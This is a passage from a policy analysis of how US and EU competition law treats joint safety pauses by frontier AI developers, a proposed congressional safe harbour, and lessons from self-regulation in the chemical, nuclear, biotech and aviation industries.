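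Section 1 requires an agreement, so a developer that decides alone to pause is generally safe, even if it does so because a rival has paused. Felstead applies this distinction to OpenAI's charter. OpenAI could stop competing with a rival on its own initiative, but the rival would presumably have to consent to OpenAI's help, and the two might then have an illegal agreement. Commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for defectors make a pause dependable, but also easier to prosecute because, as Felstead points out, they help to prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

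Only the Justice Department can bring criminal cases, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can also sue. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If a court found that a joint delay had made customers overpay by $200 million, the developers could owe $600 million, and the customers could collect the full amount from any one of them.

### Why a safety purpose may not be a defence

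The National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ethics rule against competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous engineering. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real, and called it "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

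This decision is a problem for a joint pause even if a court applies the rule of reason, because companies can't argue under that rule that competition itself is harmful. The main argument for a coordinated pause is that each developer would race if the others didn't stop. That argument is about what competition does to safety, and it closely resembles the one the engineers lost. *AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) quotes an antitrust expert who reads the decision as arguably preventing agencies from weighing other kinds of benefit against harm to competition.

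Developers could instead defend a pause on competitive grounds. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court declined to treat limits on televised college football as illegal per se, because sports teams need some joint rules to have anything to sell, but it still struck down the limits. AI developers might claim that customers won't buy autonomous agents they can't trust, and that one serious accident would ruin demand for every company's agents, so a short pause would enlarge the market. Felstead also thinks a court might be more lenient because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought the product. These arguments are plausible but untested, and a company would have to risk years of litigation to test them.

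### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which describes an agreement among developers to delay training more directly than anything in the Sherman Act.

The European Commission has already applied the ban on agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. The car makers had held back a technology that reduced harm, whereas AI developers would say they were holding back a dangerous one. That should help the developers justify a pause, but it may not stop the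 Commission from treating the pause as a restriction of competition.

Unlike the Sherman Act, Article 101 contains a written exemption. To qualify, an agreement must improve production, distribution or technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. It must also avoid unnecessary restrictions and not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. A pause by the three leading developers would have the most trouble meeting the last two conditions. Companies must judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, and can face fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover if they are wrong.

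### Which forms of cooperation are riskiest

No court appears to have ruled on safety cooperation between AI developers, so any ranking of its forms by legal risk is a matter of judgement. Felstead thinks most forms, including attacking each other's models to find flaws and exchanging incident reports, are unlikely to raise serious competition concerns.

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | Main reason | What would make it worse |
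|---|---|---|---|
| Shared safety research | Low | It produces knowledge that a company might not pay for alone | Members agree not to do their own research |
| Shared test methods | Low | Each company still decides what to do with the results | Members reveal release dates along with the tests |
| Incident reports | Low to moderate | They help others avoid the same fault, but may reveal unreleased products | Reports include prices, customers or product plans |
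| Common minimum standards | Moderate | They can improve quality, but also shut out smaller companies | The leaders write standards that only they can afford to meet |
| Joint release conditions | High | Each company gives up some freedom to decide when to sell | Members vote on each other's releases |
| Joint pause | Highest | It directly limits what companies develop | It has no specific trigger, end date or independent judge |

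Legal risk therefore rises the more a form of cooperation slows the race. The forms near the top of the table can make models safer, but they do little to slow development.

### Three developers delay training for three months

Suppose three leading developers sign a contract about dangerous hacking ability. If an outside evaluator finds that one member's new model fails an agreed test, all three must delay training similar models for three months. They can keep selling their existing models, and each sets its own prices. A model then fails the test, all three developers pause training similar models, and a large customer sues.

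The customer can prove an agreement by producing the contract. The developers could have signed separate contracts with the evaluator, which Felstead considers more defensible. But one company's failed test would still have stopped the other two from training, so a court might find a joint restraint anyway.

The customer would argue that the delay restricts output, because a model that starts training three months late will probably go on sale about three months late. The developers would answer that training is not a product and that their sales continue. The customer has the better argument, especially because models go out of date so quickly.

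The court must then choose how to judge the restriction. If it sees only an agreement to produce less, the delay is illegal per se and the developers' reasons don't matter. The developers would stress that courts have little experience of such agreements, and that this one has a definite trigger, an independent judge and an end date. Their case would be stronger if they also used the three months to repair the flaw together, since courts are more tolerant of restrictions that support a wider joint project. These facts give the developers a reasonable chance, but no guarantee, of a hearing under the rule of reason.

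Even then, the customer could argue that a less restrictive measure would have worked, such as the developers telling each other about the failed test and each deciding whether to stop. If the developers answered honestly, they would say that each would have kept training for fear that the others would too, which is the argument that the engineers lost in 1978.

A narrower contract would be legally safer. The developer whose model failed would stop, while the others would have to test their own models for the same flaw and stop only if they found it. No company with a safe model would have to hold it back, so the contract would look more like a safety standard. But a developer that found a danger might have to stop alone, which would again give it a reason not to look.

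### What protection exists now

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 protects joint research. Courts must judge the ventures it covers under the rule of reason, and members that notify the authorities in advance owe only actual damages. In the earlier example, they would owe $200 million instead of $600 million. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products, and most agreements that restrict their other research, so it probably would not cover a pause. Felstead suggests amending the Act to cover pauses that respond to a specific risk and are transparent, time-limited and open to review.

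Developers can also ask for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. The legal publication Just Security objects that these procedures often take months, which is too slow when cooperation is urgent. However, developers could submit a pausing agreement long before any model failed a test. The authorities can also work faster when they want to. In 2020 they promised to answer requests about Covid-19 projects within seven days. More importantly, a favourable letter doesn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing, and a later administration may take a different view.

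Companies are safest if a law requires them to pause, because obeying it is not a conspiracy. Official encouragement protects them much less. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support prices, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The signatories of the White House Accord would therefore take a serious risk if they used its regular meetings to agree on a pace of development.

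The government could also organise an agreement itself. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows it to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives companies an antitrust defence for what they do under them. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Dario Amodei asked for similar help in his September essay, mentioning "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". But an administration that doesn't want AI companies to slow down is unlikely to sponsor such an agreement.

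### The safe harbour before Congress

In June 2026, Republican congressman Bob Latta proposed an exemption in an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). A revised version followed in both chambers on 23 July, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks sponsor the U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Google, Encode AI and the Law Reform Institute support the proposal, according to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Schiff's office.

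The Senate bill would allow competitors to share information about listed security risks and to agree on "delaying or otherwise limiting" the training, testing, release or use of AI. The risks include:

- help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- loss of human control over an AI system;
- theft or dangerous use by hostile countries;
- self-improvement that could lead to any of these.

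Before slowing down together, companies would have to tell the Justice Department which risk they were responding to and what they planned to restrict. If someone sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no substantial part of what they did had another purpose.

The three developers in the example could probably meet these terms. They would have to give notice but would not need permission or have to wait for a reply. The bill sets no maximum length for a slowdown and keeps the notice secret, so customers and smaller rivals might not learn why new models were late. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop the slowdown, but would have to show that it was likely to increase the listed risks overall, for example by letting a less careful foreign developer take the lead.

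The July text is more favorable to companies than Latta's June version. The earlier text protected exchanges of information for "coordinating strategies" to slow down, while the new one explicitly protects the agreements themselves. It also drops the FTC notification requirement and no longer lets the agencies remove protection by finding that companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Both versions expressly deny protection for price-fixing and dividing up markets, but only in connection with information sharing. For slowdowns, the bill relies on the exclusive-purpose test.

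That test could be hard to pass, since a joint slowdown also saves its members money. If three developers each spend $10 billion a quarter racing one another, and an agreement lets them each spend 20 percent less, each saves $2 billion a quarter without losing its position. A court would have to decide whether the saving was a purpose of the agreement or only a side effect. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against a slowdown even if Congress passed the bill.

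#### The position in early December 2026

Congress does not appear to have enacted an exemption. In September, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reported that an annual defence bill now included the proposal, which it described as covering only information sharing. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) also reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. Congress was still negotiating the bill on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the exemption doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

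Companies now have less official guidance. In December 2024 the US authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. They have since asked for public comments, and several respondents wanted protection for AI safety work. Contributors to the Chamber's survey were still requesting guidance in mid-November 2026. The European Commission doesn't seem to have published guidance specific to AI safety either, but its 2023 guidelines explain how competitors can agree on sustainability standards, and that approach could serve as a model.

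The FTC's separate inquiry into AI companies examines possible risks to consumers, and the agency has not announced any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). It also covers METR, the evaluator working inside Anthropic (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). ChannelNews reported in *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA* that an FTC official said the agency was not telling the companies to stop. The inquiry could still make developers more careful about what they write to each other, since the FTC can demand documents and its chairman dislikes the idea of an exemption.

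### Would an exemption protect the leaders?

The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He called them "moat digging" because he thought the companies were asking for barriers to keep out challengers. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies have similar doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

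The American Conservative makes the fullest case that pacing would create a cartel. It argues that the leading companies are losing money on the race, and that pacing would let them spend less without fear that a more aggressive competitor would overtake them. It adds that new companies would struggle to afford to comply with the accompanying rules, and that open models might suffer most. The article also compares outside evaluators to the published freight rates that American railways once sought. Evaluators would let AI developers see which of them was secretly going faster, just as published rates let cartel members see who was secretly offering discounts.

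The comparison with the railways is sound, because inspection helps any agreement to last, whether it's good or bad for the public. Whether the claim about newcomers holds depends more on the agreement's design. If three leaders delay training for three months and nobody else has to, smaller developers gain three months on them. The agreement becomes a barrier to entry when it also binds outsiders, for instance if the leaders persuade cloud companies to serve only developers that meet their standard, or if Congress turns that standard into law. An exemption could therefore protect a voluntary pause without covering attempts to impose it on others.

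The point about spending is harder to answer, since a real safety agreement and a cartel could both reduce it. How the members use the savings would help distinguish the two. A group that moved its idle chips and engineers to safety work, and let outsiders confirm this, would look much less like a cartel than one that simply reported higher profits.

Supporters of legal protection want it limited. Felstead opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow mechanism that companies can't use to hide ordinary collusion. The Chamber found that most of its experts rejected a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and another thought regulation would be better than any agreement between the companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for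 an exemption "a ruse" and argue for structuring safety talks without one.

Guidance seems the better first step for research, tests and incident reports, which are probably lawful already. It would do less for a joint pause, because it can't stop private lawsuits. If the government wants to let developers pause together, it will probably have to sponsor the agreement or change the law.

### Has the law prevented cooperation?

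AI companies have asked for legal help for several years. Anthropic requested guidance on safety coordination in 2024, and *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. These requests are stronger evidence that the companies see a legal risk than that they would slow down if the risk disappeared, because an exemption would benefit a company whether or not it used it for safety.

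Just Security gives the best specific example, arguing that fear of antitrust law deterred a joint response to foreign developers copying American models. Lack of motivation can't easily explain the delay, since the copying cost the companies money. But by April 2026, three of them were exchanging warnings through the Frontier Model Forum without any new antitrust exemption. The law may have slowed or narrowed their cooperation, but didn't prevent it.

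Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September that the company needed no waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. His statement is consistent with the requests for an exemption if he meant research and testing, because the requests concerned a slowdown. Developers have also discussed a slowdown in public, which carries some antitrust risk. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against the marketing company Valassis, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to suggest that a competitor help end a price war. Anthropic said publicly in June that it would expect to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same, which could, on an aggressive reading, look like a similar invitation.

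A joint pause is both the legally riskiest form of cooperation and one of the most expensive commercially, so its absence doesn't show whether law or unwillingness is the obstacle. Whether developers take steps that are expensive but legally safe is more informative. Any developer could lawfully decide on its own to wait 60 days before using a new model for capability research, or to delay a release until an outside evaluator was satisfied. Anthropic has chosen a 14-day wait, and its rivals have announced even less of this kind. Competition law can't directly explain why they haven't gone further, although a developer might do so if it could lawfully secure the same promise from others.

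A draft contract for a specific pause would be much better evidence, because if developers negotiated one, submitted it to the Justice Department and abandoned it after a refusal, the law would clearly have stopped them. No such request appears to be public, though one could be pending. Until developers make such a request, lack of will explains better than the law why they have not taken unilateral steps. The law is still a serious obstacle to any joint limit on speed that they might want to sign.

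## What self-regulation achieved in other industries

AI developers made their first joint pledges in 2023, too recently for anyone to measure the long-term effects, but chemical companies, nuclear utilities, biologists and airlines have coordinated on safety for decades. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that citizens and governments consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. AI developers now face similar distrust.

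### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's US trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada. By the end of 1989 every member had to adopt it. Its six codes contained more than 100 practices on subjects such as pollution, emergencies and workers' health.

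The codes told companies what to do but not what results to achieve. A company had to keep reducing its waste, but it could choose by how much, and it could start with office paper. Each chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did, and competition law limited its use of other penalties. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, called the programme far-reaching and sophisticated but already saw that it suffered from collective action problems, in which each company gains by leaving the effort to others.

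#### Do clean companies join, or dirty ones?

Comparing members' pollution with non-members' is a poor test of a self-regulation programme because the result depends partly on which companies join, which economists call a selection effect. If clean companies join because they would have to change little, members will look good even if the programme does nothing, but members will look bad if dirty companies join to deflect criticism.

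Comparing rates of improvement doesn't solve the problem, because a dirty plant often has easy reductions left to make. Suppose dirty plants cut their pollution by 6 percent a year and clean ones by 2 percent, with or without the programme. If the dirty plants join and the clean ones don't, members will improve three times as fast as non-members, and the programme will seem to work even though it had no effect.

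King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the US government's inventory of toxic releases and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. To compare unlike plants, they estimated the emissions to expect from a plant with s employees as

α + β₁s + β₂s²,

with separate coefficients for each branch of the industry in each year. They then subtracted this estimate from the plant's actual emissions. A positive result meant that the plant was dirtier than others of its size and type.

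Dirtier companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, as were larger and better-known ones. In the main analysis, which allowed for how dirty each company was initially, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant in a second analysis, which removed permanent differences between companies by looking only at changes within each one. But in that analysis, membership's effect could be estimated only from companies that joined or left, and there were few, since membership grew only from 130 to 160. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme made members worse, and more confident that it didn't make them improve faster.

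The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates what the programme achieved.

#### More pollution, fewer accidents

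Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with selection more directly by looking for an instrumental variable, something that makes a company more likely to join but has no other effect on the plant being studied. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Pressure from regulators in New Jersey might lead Dow to join Responsible Care, and so bring its Louisiana plant into the programme, without directly changing how much that plant pollutes.

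A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by 4 percent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of reductions. The method would exaggerate the harm if Dow had moved dirty production from New Jersey to Louisiana, because pollution in Louisiana would then have risen whether or not Dow joined. It would understate the harm if Dow had used in Louisiana what it learned in New Jersey. The result is strong evidence against a large benefit and weaker evidence that the programme increased pollution.

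The same two economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3 percent. When they matched members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, the estimate was only 0.66. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but a voluntary code could plausibly reduce accidents more than pollution, because an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people and attract little notice. AI developers likewise have a stronger self-interest in preventing a security breach that makes headlines than in slowing a race whose dangers fall on everyone.

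#### What outside certification added

From 2005 the association, by then the American Chemistry Council, required outside auditors to certify every member. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared changes in members' and non-members' emissions after 2005. Across 821 plants, they found no discernible effect from certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect. Their study measures the effect of adding certification to membership, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding that membership reduced accidents.

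Auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing its environmental goals, not whether it met any particular limit on emissions. Certification also had less left to improve by 2002, because government rules then covered 75 percent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988, according to a draft of the emissions study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado 2013). The White House Accord's audits could disappoint for the first of these reasons, since they test whether each company's controls work as that company intends.

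### Nuclear power: inspectors from rival plants

In March 1979, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. That December, the US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites.

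About 20 people inspect each site every two years, spending two weeks there and several more on preparation and review. Roughly a third are permanent staff, a third are on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest come from other utilities for that inspection alone. The borrowed inspectors bring knowledge from their own plants and take new ideas back to them. INPO then grades the site from 1, the best, to 5, which triggers a shutdown. No site has received a 5 since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president reads out every grade to the 26 chief executives in a private room, and an executive whose site has a 4 must immediately explain why.

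The utilities' mutual insurer also charges higher premiums for sites with poor grades. No utility has left INPO, and the insurer would quickly consider dropping any that did.

INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. INPO keeps its grades from the public but tells the NRC when it finds serious problems. From 1984 its inspectors reported such problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. The owner responded poorly, and the NRC eventually shut the plant. When the owner proposed a plan for restarting it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan as seriously flawed, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO's criticism mattered because the plant could not reopen without the NRC's consent.

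Drawing on well over a hundred interviews, *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes self-regulation by US nuclear utilities. The title refers to the risk that an accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. US law also ties the utilities together financially, since every reactor owner must help pay if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's insurance.

#### How much credit INPO deserves

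In World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* (2010), Jim Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, listed the improvements since the 1980s. A typical reactor's output had risen from 63 percent of its maximum to about 91 percent. Automatic shutdowns at the average reactor had fallen from about seven a year to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen by a factor of six.

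Nobody can say how much of this INPO caused. All the utilities were members, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its own rules after the accident. In *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), the industry's trade association credits INPO, the regulator and the utilities' own safety culture for progress since 2000. A reactor that rarely shuts down also earns more, so many of these improvements would have been worth making for profit alone.

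Keeping the grades secret helps executives speak frankly, but it prevents outsiders from checking the grades. According to the NRC's *Review of NRC Activities in Response to Public Citizen's Comparison*, the campaign group Public Citizen compared INPO's evaluations of 56 facilities with the NRC's assessments in 1993 and reported numerous disparities. Having two sets of inspectors did not prevent every failure either. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's steel lid. The US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called this the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

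INPO also stays out of politics. Ellis said it "specifically, legally and philosophically cannot act as an advocate" for nuclear power. In the oil industry, the American Petroleum Institute both wrote safety standards and lobbied against regulation. Industry representatives told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards had increasingly become a "lowest common denominator" that almost any company could meet. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning will face the same temptation to weaken its standards if their policy staff run it.

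### Biology: a short moratorium and a leaky screen

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, postponed an experiment after colleagues warned that it might put genes from a tumour virus into bacteria that live in the human gut. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment: those that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those that inserted DNA from animal viruses. Other work with recombinant DNA could continue.

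The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the technique and had the most to gain from using it. Cohen also supplied other laboratories with a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that many of them needed for the work, on condition that they did not use it for the dangerous experiments. A frontier AI developer cannot impose a condition like this on its rivals, though a chip supplier might be able to.

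The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should remain off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this approach into detailed rules. An institution that broke them could lose its grants. Voluntary restraint therefore had to hold for less than two years before a major funder could enforce the rules.

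Paul Berg later recalled that all scientists observed the 1974 moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments. Nobody inspected the laboratories, so his claim rests on the absence of known violations. The moratorium was easy to honour because it covered few experiments and a conference was already planned to reconsider it. Scientists also had a reason to comply, because they depended on their colleagues' good opinion for publication and grants.

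The first well-known breach of the NIH rules came in 1977, when a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing a group at Harvard to copy the insulin gene. The team used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved one. This is a single case, but it suggests that competition for a valuable prize can weaken compliance even when rules carry a penalty. The rules also did not bind private companies that took no NIH money.

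Nobody has shown that the moratorium prevented any harm. The feared accidents did not happen, and the NIH began relaxing its rules within three years. That might mean the precautions worked, or that the danger was small from the start.

#### Companies that make DNA to order

Laboratories can order synthetic DNA from companies. In 2009 several of these companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to check customers and compare each order with the sequences of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Screening takes time and skilled staff, so a company that skips it can charge less and deliver sooner.

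In 2023 researchers in Kevin Esvelt's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the system with the FBI's knowledge. They ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, using simple disguises such as attaching harmless DNA to the dangerous fragment, and 36 companies shipped the DNA. Those companies may have kept their promises, since a company could have screened the order properly with software that the disguise defeated. Either way, a customer with bad intentions could have obtained the DNA.

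In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. The team had told the software's developers before publishing, and most of the developers improved their products. The improved versions caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work.

### Aviation: reports without punishment

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

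The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a system for reporting near misses the following year. It soon realised that pilots would not report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. The scheme has received well over a million reports. AI developers have no comparable protection when they admit a near miss.

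In the late 1990s, airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to cut the rate of fatal accidents in US commercial aviation by 80 percent within ten years. The team studied past crashes, estimated how many each possible remedy would have prevented, and agreed on the most effective remedies, which its members adopted voluntarily. According to the FAA, the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008.

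The FAA credits new aircraft and regulations for part of this decline, and flying had already been getting safer for decades. The oil spill commission reports that major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five in 1991, while the number of flights grew 10 to 20 times. Accidents per flight were therefore falling by roughly 10 percent a year before the team existed. Ten more years at that pace would have cut the rate by about two thirds. By this rough comparison, the team and other changes after 1997 together halved the risk that would otherwise have remained. If progress had stalled by the 1990s, as many in the industry believed, the team may deserve more credit.

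Shared data also help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of 15,214 occasions over roughly the previous three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come too close near that airport.

Aviation also shows the risk of using inspectors paid by the company they inspect. The FAA lets manufacturers' engineers approve some technical data on its behalf, an arrangement the commission praised in 2011. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, congressional investigators concluded that conflicts of interest among such engineers had weakened the FAA's oversight.

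### Clubs and commons

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash describe voluntary programmes as clubs that offer members something outsiders don't get, mainly a good reputation with customers and regulators. Companies have little reason to join if the whole industry shares that reputation. If the club doesn't check its members, companies can join and do nothing, and the reputation soon becomes worthless. Potoski and Prakash think clubs can prevent this with outside audits, published audit results and penalties, and that clubs with all three are the strongest.

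Potoski and Prakash's best-known evidence concerns ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that uses outside audits but doesn't publish the findings. In 2005 they found that certified facilities reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, modelled its own certification on ISO 14001, yet later studies found no effect. One possible reason is that facilities chose ISO 14001 individually, whereas Responsible Care required every member to be certified, including reluctant ones. If so, some of ISO 14001's apparent benefit may come from differences between the facilities that chose to join and those that didn't, although Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for this.

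Developers that keep racing would also benefit from a slowdown in AI, so a pacing agreement would need to attract members with benefits that only they receive, such as cheaper insurance or preference in government contracts.

Elinor Ostrom, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, asked a related question in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that local people had shared, some of them for centuries, without ruining them. The lasting arrangements tended to have eight features:

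- clear limits on who may use the resource;
- rules that suit local conditions;
- a say for users in changing the rules;
- monitors who are users themselves or answer to them;
- penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences;
- cheap ways to settle disputes;
- a government that respects the users' right to organise;
- for large resources, small groups nested inside bigger ones.

A 2010 review of 91 studies by Michael Cox and two colleagues found that the evidence supported these principles reasonably well.

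INPO had most of these features. Its members were easy to identify, staff from other plants inspected them, and a badly run plant faced first embarrassment, then higher insurance premiums, then a visit from the regulator. Responsible Care had clear membership and gave members a say in the rules, but before 2005 it had no independent monitoring and never used its one serious penalty.

King and Lenox identify a deeper problem with Responsible Care. Chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation, which they could do by advertising as well as by polluting less. A fishing village has no such alternative, because it runs out of fish if its members overfish. AI developers share a reputation too, and could improve it by publishing better documents instead of building safer models. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who know the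 industry but don't belong to it.

Death rates on offshore oil rigs support the case for a strong regulator. Between 2004 and 2009, rig workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in US waters as in European ones, according to the oil spill commission. Many of the same companies operated in both places, so differences between companies cannot easily explain the gap. European regulators required each operator to show that it had identified and controlled its hazards, while US regulators relied more on voluntary practices.

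### How AI developers compare

| Condition | Where it helped | AI developers in early December 2026 | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | 26 utilities ran every US nuclear plant | Six companies signed the White House Accord | Strong Chinese and open-model developers are outside it |
| Shared reputation | One meltdown threatened every utility | Anthropic told investors that an incident at any developer could hurt all of them | A developer may also win customers by looking safer than its rivals |
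| Inspection | INPO visited every plant every two years | Embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic | Nobody has a settled test for whether an advanced model is safe, and rivals' staff could learn trade secrets |
| Sanctions | Bad grades raised premiums, and the NIH could withdraw grants | The Accord has no penalty, and California's fines reach only $1 million | Developers don't depend on one insurer or funder |
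| Regulator in reserve | The NRC could close a plant | The EU can fine developers, but no US agency licenses frontier models | Developers can move a training run to another country, but utilities couldn't move a reactor |
| Small prize for arriving first | A utility gained little when another's plant closed | A lead brings customers, capital and perhaps a lasting advantage | None of the four industries offered a prize this large for racing |

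The last row of the table matters most. In the 1980s most American utilities had a regional monopoly, so a company in Ohio lost no customers by lending its best engineers to a plant in Pennsylvania. Airlines compete for passengers, but an airline gives up almost nothing by warning the others about a confusing airport approach.

In the repeated game described earlier, mutual care has a payoff of 3. A developer that could win most of the market by cheating needed a δ (the weight it puts on the next round) of at least 0.78 to stay careful. If the payoff from cheating is only 3.2, as it might be for a utility that neglects maintenance, the threshold falls to 0.09, which almost any company would meet. INPO's success is therefore weak evidence that AI developers could keep an agreement on speed, even with equally good inspectors.

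Self-regulation in other industries suggests that AI developers are more likely to succeed at inspecting safeguards and sharing reports of near misses than at slowing down together. Inspections and reports would do little to reduce a developer's lead. The closest precedent for a joint slowdown is the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA research, which stopped two kinds of experiment for seven months, before any company had sold a product made with the technique.
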